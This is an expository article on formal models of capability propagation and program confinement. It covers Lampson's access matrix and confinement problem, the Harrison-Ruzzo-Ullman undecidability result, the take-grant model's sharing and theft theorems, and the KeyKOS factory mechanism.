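# Formal models of how capabilities spread, and proofs that a program can be confined

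## Capabilities and the confinement problem

In an operating system built on capability-based security, a program can act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and carries the right to perform certain operations on it. Programs can pass capabilities to one another, so a program may gain abilities over time. Since the 1970s computer scientists have modelled mathematically how capabilities spread, and for some systems they have proved limits on that spread. One use of such limits is to confine a program, which means running it so that it cannot pass anything to the outside world, or change anything there, except through channels its user authorised.

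Programs need protection from one another because they share machines. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wrote that the first protection mechanisms were meant to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users. He added that all the same reasons apply equally to programs. For example, an error in one module should not damage another, and a company that sells the use of a program may want customers to run it without being able to read it.

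### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A subject is an active program or thread. An object is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a stretch of memory, a printer, or another program. Lampson represented subjects' access to objects as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain") and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The protection state is the contents of the whole table at a given moment.

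Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave a small example. Two processes, Sam and Joe, start with no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so becomes the owner of both. Sam then gives Joe the right to execute Code and the right to read Data. Without the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the matrix now looks like this:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
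| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. The system can instead store it by column, attaching to each object an access control list of who may use it. Or it can store the table by row, attaching to each subject a list of capabilities, each of which specifies an object and how the subject may use it.

### The capability

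Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a hypothetical supervisor, the core program that runs a computer shared by many users. Each computation has a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry points to an object and indicates the permitted actions, which for a segment of memory are some combination of reading, writing and executing. The computation gives the supervisor an index number and never handles the pointer itself. The supervisor looks up that entry and checks the action against it. A program cannot forge a capability, because any number it makes up can only select an entry already in its own list.

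A program that prints reports might have a C-list with three entries: its own code, with the right to execute; a segment holding the text of the report, with the right to read; and the output function of the printer. The program can read the text and print it. It cannot open a file, even without a rule forbidding it, because that requires a capability for the file or for a directory that lists it, and the C-list contains neither. If the program refers to a fourth entry or tries to write to the text segment, the supervisor suspends it and starts a process in the computation that set it up.

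In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, which it has to look up itself, so it must run with permission to open any file its user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) opens both files first and passes `cat` two open connections, which are all it needs to copy the file. Unix still runs `cat` with all of the user's permissions, whereas a capability system would give it only the two connections.

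### What a program may hold later

A graph can represent the same protection state as the matrix. Each subject and object is a node, and each entry is an arrow from the subject to the object, labelled with the rights. The matrix for Sam and Joe becomes four arrows. They show what each process can do directly at this moment, but not what rights it may hold a few operations later.

If a third process, Ann, is added with no rights, Sam can give her the right to read Data because he owns the file. If Sam is trusted not to do so, he can be removed from the matrix. Ann can then never read Data under the rules of the 1976 example, because only an owner can confer rights over a file and Joe does not own Data. But if the rules let any subject copy a right it holds into another subject's row, Joe can give Ann the right to read Data in a single step, even though the matrix is the same. Lampson's own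 rules restricted such copying by letting a subject that was not the owner copy only rights that carried a "copy flag", so that a half-debugged program could not give access away.

The rules for changing the matrix therefore matter as much as the matrix. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use this point against the common belief that access control lists and capability lists are equivalent because both record the same table. The two kinds of system have different rules for changing that table. In the capability systems they describe, a subject can pass on a capability only if it already holds both that capability and one for the recipient. So if no path of arrows joins two parts of the graph, no sequence of operations can join them.

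Where a path does exist, a capability can travel a long way along it. Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, give a case from Hydra, a capability system built at Carnegie-Mellon University. User-1 can read and write a file. User-1 and User-2 share an object called Comm-1, and User-2 and User-3 share another called Comm-2. The capability spreads as follows:

1. User-1 stores a read-only capability for the file in Comm-1.
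2. User-2 loads it from Comm-1 and stores it in Comm-2.
3. User-3 loads it from Comm-2 and can now read the file.

At the start, User-3 had no arrow to the file or to any object it shared with User-1. User-2 can also store the capability for Comm-1 itself in Comm-2. User-3 can then collect whatever User-1 leaves in Comm-1 without further help from User-2.

The safety question is whether any sequence of operations could give a particular subject a particular right over a particular object. Harrison and colleagues formalized this by calling a starting state unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands enters that right in a cell that did not already contain it. They counted even a right that a command enters and immediately deletes, because in a real system data could move before the deletion. They also advised removing trusted subjects from the matrix first, as with Sam above, since otherwise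 the answer is trivially "unsafe". They proved that no single algorithm can answer the question for every set of rules, but it may still be answerable for particular sets.

### Permission and authority

The safety question concerns rights, but a program can have effects that its own rights don't account for. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish permission from authority. A permission is a right that a subject can exercise directly because it holds the capability. Authority includes every effect the subject can cause, directly or through other programs.

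For example, suppose a lookup program has a read capability for the system's password file and a channel to a report program that carries text but no capabilities. The report program has no capability for the file and no way to get one. If the lookup program sends it a copy of the text, the report program has authority to read the file without ever having permission. The correct answer to the safety question, whether the report program can ever get a capability for the file, is still "never", even though the program receives the file's contents.

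Authority thus depends on what programs do as well as on which capabilities they hold. If the lookup program never forwards anything, the report program has no authority over the file. An analyst who does not know the code can assume that every program does the worst that the rules allow, and work from the arrangement of arrows alone. The answer to whether a program can gain authority over the file is then either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Miller and Shapiro recommend also examining how some of the programs behave, which can turn a "maybe" into a "no".

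The definitions of permission and authority stayed informal for years. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed precise ones for a small object-oriented language, with separate bounds for the present and the future. Usage also varies. Miller and colleagues, for example, use "authority" for a subject's ability to access a resource, which is much closer to permission. Readers of a theorem about authority therefore have to check which meaning it uses.

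### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access to the customer's other files, the service can do harm in two ways. It may give wrong results, which at least leave the customer with evidence, or it may leak the data to its owner, which the customer will generally never discover. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data. The program need not work properly under confinement, and it may fail when it tries to get data out.

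Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can keep the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file and grant the owner access, or send the owner a message. A less obvious leak is the bill, which the owner has to receive and which can carry a few bits or tens of bits even in a restricted form.

Another leak uses file locks. Suppose a program can't open a file while another program has it open. The service opens a file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. A second program tries to open the same file, and a failure means 1. Two more files act as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to confirm that it has arrived. With these three files the service can send any number of bits without writing to any of them.

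In the last leak on the list, the service sends information without using a file. It alternates between heavy computing and heavy input and output, and another program observes how fast the system runs. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the system's performance.

Lampson sorted leaks from a confined program into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels. A covert channel signals through something not meant for communication, such as timing or the load on the machine. An overt channel is one the system provides for passing or keeping information, such as a message or a file. File locks are hard to classify. Lampson counted them as storage because the supervisor keeps a value that one program sets and another can detect, but nobody designed locks to carry messages.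 A proof about storage will cover locks only if its model of the system includes them.

Lampson's first remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This is sufficient but impractical, since even a request to the supervisor is a call. A milder rule lets the confined program call others if each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. A purchase order does this for a bill by fixing the price in advance. To control system load, the supervisor would have to slow the service down or generate spurious disk traffic. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson offered all this as a plausibility argument and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

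Capabilities mainly address the overt part of the problem. Miller and Shapiro compare the service to a pocket calculator whose maker the buyer does not trust. The buyer can safely enter private figures because no wires lead out of the box. In a capability system, the capabilities are the wires, so a customer who takes only code from the maker and supplies every capability the new program starts with can see exactly where they lead.

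### Obtaining, changing and signalling

A proof of confinement may establish limits on the capabilities a program can obtain, on what it can change, or on what it can learn and signal. A limit on one does not guarantee a limit on the others, as Hydra shows. Cohen and Jefferson imagine a user, Nelson, who runs a tax program on a record of his income. Leaking even one bit could harm him, such as whether he has controlling interests in more than ten major banks.

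Hydra lets Nelson hand over the capability for the record in a form that the tax program cannot store outside its own running environment. The program can still leak the data by creating a new object, copying the record into it and sharing a capability for the copy.

Nelson can close that route by calling the program through a capability that lacks the right to modify. Hydra then removes the right to modify from every capability the program brought with it, but leaves the capabilities Nelson passes in as arguments unchanged. The program can fill in Nelson's tax form but cannot alter any of its maker's objects. It may still be able to read them, so its maker could keep feeding it information. Cohen and Jefferson also concede that the program's pattern of memory access might cause interference that a spy could detect, so signalling remains possible.

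Hydra enforced these limits while programs ran. Its designers also considered certifying programs in advance, but judged that certification was "still an art". Machine-checked proof is the modern form of advance certification. Researchers state the system's rules and the desired property in a formal language, and a checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. The program checks only the reasoning from the assumptions to the theorem, so the result can still fail on a real machine if an assumption about the hardware is false.

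## The take-grant model, 1976 to 1981

Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can work as a computer, and so proved that no general algorithm can decide the safety question. In their model, the rules of a protection system are a list of commands, each of which tests whether certain rights are in certain cells of the matrix. If they all are, the command performs a fixed series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or an object. The commands contain no loops, but together they can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape of cells.

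### An access matrix that computes

Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the machine's reading head also holds a right named after the machine's current state. For a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q, the matrix is:

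| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's instruction for state q and symbol X is to write Y, move left and go into state p. The matching command tests whether s1 owns s2 and whether s2 holds q and X over itself. If so, it deletes q and X, enters Y in their place, and enters p in the cell where s1 holds W. The access right "end" marks the last cell visited so far. When the head moves beyond it, another command creates a new subject and moves "end" there.

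At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system. Because a universal Turing machine can imitate all the others, there is even one fixed list of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

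A real system can hold only a limited number of objects, so the question is decidable in principle, but not easy. Even without commands that create objects, the problem is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single basic operation. They considered such systems unrealistic, and indeed no command in them can both create a file and make its creator the owner.

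Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. A proof about single-operation commands wrongly assumed that deletions can never help cause a leak, and an argument reducing the safety question for one particular object to the question for a right in general was faulty. Neither error affects the main theorem. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and showed that safety is also undecidable for one particular subject and one particular object, which is the question that matters to someone worried about a single file.

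Anyone trying to verify an operating system therefore had to study a particular system or a restricted kind of system.

### The four rules

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, gave such an algorithm for one small set of rules. They observed that people kept breaking supposedly secure systems within hours, partly because simple protection operations can interact in very complex ways that informal arguments miss. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, treated the case where everything in the system is a subject. The rules became known as the take-grant model.

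The protection state is again a graph of labelled arrows between nodes, here called vertices. The take right, written t, lets its holder copy capabilities out of the vertex the arrow points to, and the grant right, written g, lets its holder put capabilities into that vertex. All other rights, such as read and write, are inert, which means that the rules can copy them but never depend on them. No vertex has an arrow to itself.

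Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, stated the rules as follows. In each rule, x must be a subject, and x, y and z must be different vertices.

- **Take.** If x has take over y, and y has a set of rights β over z, then x can acquire any subset α of β over z. The short form is "x takes (α to z) from y".
- **Grant.** If x has grant over y, and x has a set of rights β over z, then x can give y any subset α of β over z. The short form is "x grants (α to z) to y".
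- **Create.** x can add a new vertex, either a subject or an object, and start with any non-empty set of rights over it.
- **Remove.** x can delete any of its own rights over y.

Take and grant copy rights, so the original holder keeps them. Only x acts in both rules, so y and z may be passive. Lipton and Snyder's version also had a "call" rule, which Snyder dropped as inessential. The first machine-checked model of seL4 uses another variant.

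The take-grant model needed its own proof that safety is decidable, because no general theorem guarantees it under these rules. Create both adds a vertex and enters rights over it, so the algorithm for single-operation commands does not apply. Take and grant each test for two rights. According to Sandhu's *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* (1991), Harrison and Ruzzo had proved that commands with two tests are enough to make safety undecidable, even if nothing is ever deleted.

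### Rights that flow against the arrow

Suppose a program A has take over a program B, and A may read a file F. B has no rights at all. The arrow from A to B suggests that A can get whatever B has, and that B can get nothing from A. But if both programs cooperate, B can obtain the right to read F in four steps:

1. B creates a new object V, with take and grant over it.
2. A takes (grant to V) from B. The rule allows this because A has take over B, and B has grant over V.
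3. A grants (read to F) to V. It now has grant over V, and it has had read over F all along.
4. B takes (read to F) from V, using the take right it has held since it created V.

B can now read F, although it never held any right over A. In step 2, A used the arrow between them in the usual way, to take a right from B. A then used that right to pass B the right to read F.

The same trick works for grant. Suppose A has the grant right over B, and B has the right to read F. A creates V, with take and grant rights over it, and grants B the grant right over V. B then grants V the right to read F, and A takes that right from V. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, concludes that, in general, two cooperating subjects can pass rights in either direction along an arrow labelled take or grant.

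A system designer with only these two rights therefore cannot build a one-way channel for capabilities between programs that might collude. EROS later added weak capabilities, through which a program can fetch only read-only capabilities. The direction matters if one side is passive or does not cooperate. If B were a file directory, it could not create V, and if A did nothing after step 1, B would be left with an empty object.

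### When a right can be shared

For a graph that contains only subjects, the answer follows almost at once. Lipton and Snyder proved that a subject P can acquire a right over Q if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Some subject S already holds that right over Q.
2. A path of take and grant arrows joins P to S, regardless of which way the arrows point.

The right travels along the path one arrow at a time, with or against the arrow. P can acquire several rights over Q from different holders, but a path must join P to each holder.

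Passive objects complicate matters because they can't carry out their share of the steps. Suppose that S may read a file F, that P wants to read it too, and that each of them has one right over a third vertex M. Whether P can succeed depends on those rights and on whether M can act:

| P's right over M | S's right over M | M is a passive object | M is a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | grant | P can get the right | P can get the right |
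| grant | take | P can get the right | P can get the right |
| take | take | never | only if M helps |
| grant | grant | never | only if M helps |

If P has the take right over M and S has the grant right over it, S can put the capability in M and P can take it out. This doesn't work if both have only take, because neither can put anything in, or if both have only grant, because neither can take anything out.

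The case where P has grant over M and S has take is less obvious, because P can only put rights into M and S can only take them out. P creates V with take and grant over it, then grants (grant to V) to M. S takes that right from M and uses it to grant (read to F) to V, and P takes (read to F) from V. So rights can move in both directions between two subjects when one has take over a passive object and the other has grant over it.

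The general theorem, which Snyder credits to Jones and colleagues, needs four terms:

- An **island** is a largest possible group of subjects joined to one another by take and grant arrows, with no objects in between. Whatever right one member holds, every other member can get.
- A **bridge** is a path between two subjects that lets rights pass even though everything between them is passive. There are two forms. In one, a chain of take arrows leads all the way from one subject to the other. In the other, a chain of take arrows leads from one subject to a grant right over some vertex, and a chain of take arrows leads from the other subject to the same vertex. Either chain may have no arrows in it.
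- A subject **initially spans** to a vertex if a chain of take arrows, possibly empty, followed by one grant arrow leads from the subject to the vertex. The subject can then put rights into it.
- A subject **terminally spans** to a vertex if a chain of take arrows leads from the subject to the vertex. The subject can then take rights out of it.

P can acquire a right over Q that it does not already hold if and only if all of the following are true of the starting graph:

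1. Some vertex S holds the right over Q.
2. Some subject either is P or initially spans to P.
3. Some subject either is S or terminally spans to S.
4. A series of islands leads from the subject in condition 2 to the subject in condition 3, with a bridge from each island to the next.

If both subjects are in the same island, condition 4 holds without any bridge. As an example of the other conditions, suppose that a passive folder D holds the right to read F, that a program S has take over D and grant over the letter box M, and that P has take over M. S terminally spans to D, and the path through M is a bridge. S takes (read to F) from D and grants it to M, and P takes it from M. Without S's right over D, P could never get the right to read F, however long the programs kept creating objects and exchanging capabilities.

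Snyder defined sharing in terms of sequences of rule applications of any length, but the theorem's conditions depend only on the starting graph. An analyst can therefore determine whether any sequence would allow a right to be shared by examining that graph alone.

### Why unlimited creation does no harm

The test runs in linear time in the number of vertices and arrows, because it only has to look for certain kinds of path, which standard graph searches can find quickly. It is less obvious why the test can ignore vertices that subjects might create later, since creating subjects makes the tape grow without limit in the Turing machine construction.

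Bishop's proof explains the difference. It starts with any sequence of steps by which P acquires the right. It drops the remove steps, because they never add an arrow, and moves all the create steps to the front, because they need no rights. After the create steps, each new vertex is connected to the original graph only through the subject that created it, directly or through its other creations. A path that enters a subject's cluster of new vertices therefore has to leave through the same subject, so the cluster cannot join two parts of the graph that were separate before.

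New vertices cannot produce new kinds of right over existing ones. A rule can add an arrow carrying a given right to an existing vertex only if another arrow already carries that right to it.

In the four-step example, V was necessary for the transfer, but A and B were connected before V existed. Creation gives connected subjects more convenient ways to exchange rights, but it does not help unconnected subjects do so.

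### Theft

The sharing theorem assumes that P has every subject's full cooperation. Snyder dropped part of this assumption by asking when P can acquire a right that its owners will not give away. In his definition, P steals a right over Q if P does not hold it at the start, some sequence of steps gives it to P, and nobody who held it at the start ever grants it to anyone.

If the thief P is itself a subject, theft is possible if and only if P can acquire the take right over some owner of the right being stolen. The reason is that the first step giving the stolen right to anyone new must be a take from an owner. It cannot be a create or a remove, and it cannot be a grant because only the original owners hold the right at that point and they do not grant it. The sharing theorem can be used to check whether P can get the take right it needs, so the test for theft is also linear.

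Whether a right can be stolen depends on the direction of the take arrow. If A has take over B and A may read F, B cannot steal the right to read F, because nobody has take over A and no sequence of steps can create such an arrow. If B could read F instead, A could steal the right in a single step. Under the sharing theorem, the right can be shared in both cases.

Under Snyder's definition of theft, an owner can still cause a theft by mistake. Suppose that S has the right to read a file Q, the grant right over P, and the take right over a folder R, and that R contains a take capability for S. S never grants anyone the right to read Q, but it does grant P the take right over R, which may look harmless. P then takes (take to S) from R and uses it to take (read to Q) from S. Snyder allowed for this deliberately, because someone could trick an owner into helping, but noted that a definition in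 which owners do nothing would be equally reasonable.

### Counting conspirators

Snyder also asked how many subjects must take part in a transfer. He counted the subjects that initiate at least one step, which he called conspirators. If A has grant over B and may read F, A can pass that right to B without help, so the number is one. If A has take over B instead, the four-step exchange needs both subjects to act, so the number is two. If P and S both have take over a subject M, M must act as well, so the number is three.

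For larger graphs, Snyder defined a subject's access set, the region it directly controls, as the subject and every vertex to which it initially or terminally spans. He then drew a conspiracy graph with one vertex for each subject. A line joins two subjects if their access sets share a vertex through which one can pass a right to the other. A shared vertex does not count if both subjects can only take rights from it or both can only put rights into it.

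Snyder proved that the minimum number of conspirators is the number of vertices on the shortest path through this second graph. The path runs from a subject that holds the right, or can take it from a holder, to a subject that is the recipient or can put rights into the recipient. An earlier lower bound by Budd and Lipton was much weaker. For one family of graphs it gave zero, while the true number is n + 2, where n grows with the graph.

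Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, suggested using the number of subjects that must cooperate in a transfer as a rough measure of how likely it is, because many collaborators are harder to recruit than few. This is reasonable if different people control the subjects, but misleading if one attacker controls several of them or the same flaw affects many copies of one program.

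Snyder left two problems open. Building the conspiracy graph as he described takes about n² operations for n subjects, so counting the conspirators takes longer than deciding whether a right can be shared. He also had no method for identifying the conspirators afterwards, since they can remove the rights that would reveal their involvement.

### From rights to information

The sharing theorem covers permission, but not the wider authority a subject gains when others pass it information. Bishop and Snyder therefore distinguished de jure acquisition, in which a user reads something by using a right, from de facto acquisition, in which the information reaches the user another way, usually with help. In their paper's title, "authority" means the right itself.

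Their example has three users. Abel has take over Baker. Baker and Charlie can both read and write a shared mailbox, and Charlie can also read and write a private file. The contents of the file reach Abel like this:

1. Abel takes (read to the mailbox) from Baker.
2. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, perhaps in the belief that only Baker will see it.
3. Abel reads the mailbox.

No take or grant arrow leads to or from Charlie, so by the sharing theorem Abel can never acquire a right over the file. Abel instead gets a copy, which may be incomplete and will not change when Charlie updates the original, but these limits make little difference if the file contains a secret.

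To analyse such cases, Bishop and Snyder added dashed arrows to the graph. A dashed arrow from x to z means that information held by z can reach x. It is not a right, so nobody can take it or grant it. Four rules add dashed arrows:

- **Post:** x can read y, and z can write to y. Both x and z must be subjects.
- **Pass:** y can read z and write to x. Only y must be a subject.
- **Spy:** x can read y, and y can read z. Both x and y must be subjects.
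- **Find:** z can write to y, and y can write to x. Both y and z must be subjects.

The rules can build on one another because a later step can use a dashed arrow as a read arrow. If the rights in the graph stay fixed, information can flow from z to x exactly when a suitable path of reads and writes joins them, with a subject to perform each one. Two passive objects in a row block such a path because neither can move the data to the other.

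When rights can move as well, information reaches x if x can acquire the right to read z, or if a chain of subjects leads from x to z. Each pair of neighbours in the chain must have either a bridge or what Bishop and Snyder called a connection. Two neighbours have a connection in any of three cases:

- The one nearer x can obtain the right to read the other.
- The one nearer z can obtain the right to write to the other.
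- The one nearer x can obtain the right to read some object, and the one nearer z can obtain the right to write to it.

A bridge is enough because the two subjects can use it to set up their own mailbox. This test also runs in linear time.

Unlike a bridge, a connection can be one-way. If Charlie could write to the mailbox but not read it, information could leave Charlie by that route but not return. In this model, read and write rights can therefore limit data flow between colluding programs to one direction, while take and grant rights always open a route both ways.

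In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1988), Bishop combined this work with Snyder's by asking when information can leak even though those who can read it directly are unwilling to release it. In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1990), he showed that Lampson's total isolation requires that no bridge or connection exist between any two subjects. This condition on the graph is exact, but it covers only the flows that the rules describe. Bishop and Snyder called their four rules a representative sample and expected some real systems to have others. The condition also doesn't cover signals that a program sends by slowing the machine down, since these need no arrow in the graph.

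### Criticisms and replies

Bishop and Snyder considered their assumption of perfect cooperation prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They noted that an analyst can relax it by asking about theft or by counting conspirators.

Like any analysis of the arrows alone, this one assumes the worst, so a "never" is reliable but a "yes" means only "maybe". False alarms are common in useful systems. If one well-behaved server has take or grant over every other program, all of them fall into one island, and by the theorem any of them could get anything that any other holds. The theft theorem helps only a little, because it assumes that a right's owners won't grant it but that everyone else will help the thief.

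Another drawback, as Sandhu pointed out, is that each new assumption about how subjects behave requires a new analysis and a new theorem. His Schematic Protection Model avoids this by giving every subject and object a fixed type. A table, fixed at setup, lists which types of capability a subject of one type may copy to a subject of another. To reproduce Snyder's notion of theft, Sandhu made some subjects "trusted" and some entities "confidential", and removed the table entries that would let a trusted subject grant the protected rights over confidential entities. To add the assumption that trusted subjects grant take rights only to one another, the analyst changes the table again and runs the same algorithm.

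Sandhu's model is more flexible, but safety in it is not always decidable. It is decidable if no chain of creation leads from a type back to itself, and in some cases where subjects can create others of their own type. Sandhu thought the systems people actually want meet these conditions.

A second objection, from Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph*, is that a subject in the take-grant model can grant someone all of its rights or none of them, which makes the model ill-suited to practical use. Taken literally, this is wrong about the grant rule, which lets a subject hand over any subset of its rights over one vertex. But the subject chooses the subset, and the system's designer cannot restrict that choice. For example, the model cannot express a rule that a program may pass on the right to read a file but not the right to write to it. A safety analysis must therefore assume that a subject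 able to pass on one of its rights can pass on all of them.

Sandhu's model addresses this with the type table and a copy flag like Lampson's. Dacier and Deswarte start from Sandhu's later model, the typed access matrix, in which a command can grant one right over one object. They add a graph whose vertices are sets of privileges. An arrow from one set to another means that anyone who can get the first can also get the second.

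Their reason for doing so partly supports the older model, since real systems often transfer many rights at once. On Unix, for example, a file called .rhosts lists remote users who may log in as its owner without a password. Anyone who can write to that file can gain almost all of its owner's rights.

Whether the model suits real systems also depends on how far its users may adapt it. Bishop found that the four basic rules were not enough for some security policies and changed them, for example by restricting the rights that a creator can have over a new vertex. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, used an extended version to examine an existing computer system for weaknesses and derived fixes. It concluded that the model, with the proper extensions, can be used to find security flaws in existing systems.

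All these results are about graphs. Bishop called a model "safe" if no sequence of steps can transfer the right or information in question. He reserved "secure" for a concrete system whose model is safe and that implements the model correctly. He wrote that analyses of safety were far more common than proofs of security because correct implementation is so hard to demonstrate.

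## The KeyKOS factory, 1983 to 1986

KeyKOS was a commercial operating system in which programs could act only through capabilities. Tymshare started developing it in 1975 for a time-sharing service whose customers shared mainframes but did not trust one another. KeyKOS began running production applications in January 1983, according to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues. Its designers addressed the confinement problem with the factory, a trusted service that creates programs for customers. Before using a factory, a customer can check whether the programs it creates will start with any unapproved capability that could carry data out.

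### Pages, nodes and domains

KeyKOS documents call a capability a key. A page holds 4,096 bytes of data or code and cannot hold keys. A node has 16 slots, each holding one key. Only the kernel, the privileged core of the system, can access the bits that make up a key, so a program cannot forge one by writing the right bytes into a page.

A domain is an active program together with its memory and keys, which makes it a subject in the access matrix. It consists of three nodes, one of which holds the 16 keys that the program can use. As with a C-list, the program refers to a key by its slot number. The program uses a key by sending a message through it, and the message can contain data and up to four more keys. A key to another domain lets its holder send messages to that domain but not examine its code, memory or keys. The receiving domain gains no rights except through the keys in the message.

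Programs get their storage from space banks. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, describes each transaction as a purchase. The bank picks an unused page or node, clears it and returns a new key to it. At that moment only the bank and the buyer have a key to that storage. Programs get processor time from a similar object, the meter.

### Why a read-only key to a node is too strong

Suppose that a node R holds a key to a second node N, and that N holds a read-write key to a page P. The owner wants another program to read all of this without being able to change any of it. KeyKOS has a fetch key, which lets its holder copy keys out of a node but not put any in. If the owner hands over a fetch key to R, the other program can still change the page:

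1. It fetches the key to N from R.
2. It uses that key to fetch the read-write key to P from N.
3. It writes to P.

The fetch key protects R itself but nothing below it. Like the take right, it delivers whatever is in the slot at full strength.

The KeyKOS designers therefore added the sense key, which works like a fetch key except that the kernel weakens every key on its way out:

| Key in the node | What the holder of a sense key receives |
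|---|---|
| Any key that allows fetching from another node | A sense key to that node |
| A key to a page | A read-only key to that page |
| A key to a larger segment of memory | A read-only key to it that cannot call the segment's keeper |
| A number, or a key to one of a few harmless kernel services | The same key |
| Anything else, including a key to a domain | A null key, which gives no rights |

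A keeper is a program that the kernel calls when a memory access fails. A program could signal the keeper by causing such a failure on purpose, so the weakened key has to prevent that. A key to a domain becomes null because a message to a domain can carry anything.

With a sense key to R, the other program can get a sense key to N and then a read-only key to P. The program can't change anything in the structure, however deep it goes. Hardy knew of no earlier capability system with a read-only key to a whole structure.

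The sense key also provides the one-way channel that take and grant rights alone cannot. If A has only a sense key to B instead of the take right, step 2 of the four-step exchange gives A a sense key to V instead of the grant right. A can put nothing into V, so the exchange stops there.

### Building a factory

The most detailed account of the factory is Hardy's *Computer security system*, a patent granted in April 1986. It calls the person or program that supplies the code the builder, and the customer the requestor. They proceed as follows:

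1. The builder calls a system service, the factory creator, and receives a builder's key to a new, empty factory.
2. The builder installs up to 19 keys: one for the program, 16 for the program's own use and two for handling and debugging its faults.
3. The builder seals the factory. From then on the builder can't add keys that lead outside. In return the builder gets a requestor's key, which can go to any number of customers.
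4. The customer checks which keys in the factory lead outside.
5. If satisfied, the customer calls the factory through the requestor's key and supplies a space bank, a meter and, if the program needs it, one further key of the customer's choice.
6. The factory makes a new domain out of the customer's storage, installs the program and starts it. The new program then sends the customer a key to itself.

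In step 2 the builder must declare each key as a sensory key, a requestor's key to another factory, or a hole. A sensory key cannot be used to write or send anything, directly or indirectly. A hole is a key that might be used to do so.

The factory checks the builder's declaration. It uses a kernel service to confirm that a key declared as sensory is sensory. It consults the single service that creates the domains for all factories to confirm that a requestor's key leads to a genuine factory. A builder can declare any key as a hole, but cannot get a hole accepted as something else.

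A requestor's key to another factory needs separate treatment because that factory may have holes of its own. When the builder installs such a key, the first factory adds the second factory's holes to its own list. The second factory cannot acquire new holes later, because it issued no requestor's keys until its builder had sealed it.

Suppose the builder wants to offer a tax program like the one Nelson used on Hydra, and installs four keys:

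| Key | Declared as | Effect on the list of holes |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Sensory | None |
| A table of tax rates | Sensory | None |
| A factory for sorting programs, with no holes | Requestor's key | None |
| A billing program | Hole | Adds the billing key |

The tax program also needs memory for its variables. If it had a read-write key to the builder's own memory, it could leave data there for the builder to see. Hardy solved this with virtual copies. The new program starts with read-only access to the builder's pages. When it first tries to write to one of them, a keeper copies that page into the customer's storage, where the builder can't see it, and substitutes the copy.

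### Checking for holes

The customer makes the check with a second factory, the reference factory, which contains every hole the customer will accept. The customer passes it the requestor's key to the suspect factory, and the reference factory compares the two lists of holes. It returns 0 if the suspect factory has no holes beyond those in the reference, 1 if it has at least one other, and 2 if the key is not a requestor's key.

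Comparing the tax program's factory with a reference factory that has no holes returns 1 because of the billing key. If the customer adds the same billing key to the reference factory, the result is 0. The comparison matches only identical keys, so a customer can accept a hole this way only after obtaining a copy of the key, either directly or through another factory that contains it. The method therefore works for a public service but not for a channel that the builder keeps private.

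Without the result 2, a builder could write an ordinary program that imitated a factory and always reported that it had no holes. The reference factory asks the trusted service whether the key leads to a real factory, so it does not rely on that program's own answer.

The check doesn't examine the program's code, so it works for a program that the customer cannot read and gives the same answer whether the program is honest or malicious. But it cannot show whether an accepted hole is safe. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues note in *Security in KeyKOS* (1986) that a customer who accepts a hole must trust the code at the other end. In the example, a dishonest billing program could accept the customer's income as part of the bill.

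A check at the start is enough because of the way keys spread. A factory with no holes gives the new program only four sources of further keys:

- Its sensory keys, through which it can fetch only more sensory keys.
- Other factories without holes, whose products are in the same position as the program itself.
- Whatever the customer supplies, including new storage from the customer's bank.
- The trusted service that created its domain.

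If the trusted services work correctly, the program can't use a key to send anything out unless the customer provides a suitable one. As in the take-grant model, creating new objects doesn't give the program a new way to send anything out. But the customer can undo the protection by mistake, for instance by passing the program a key to a directory that the builder can read.

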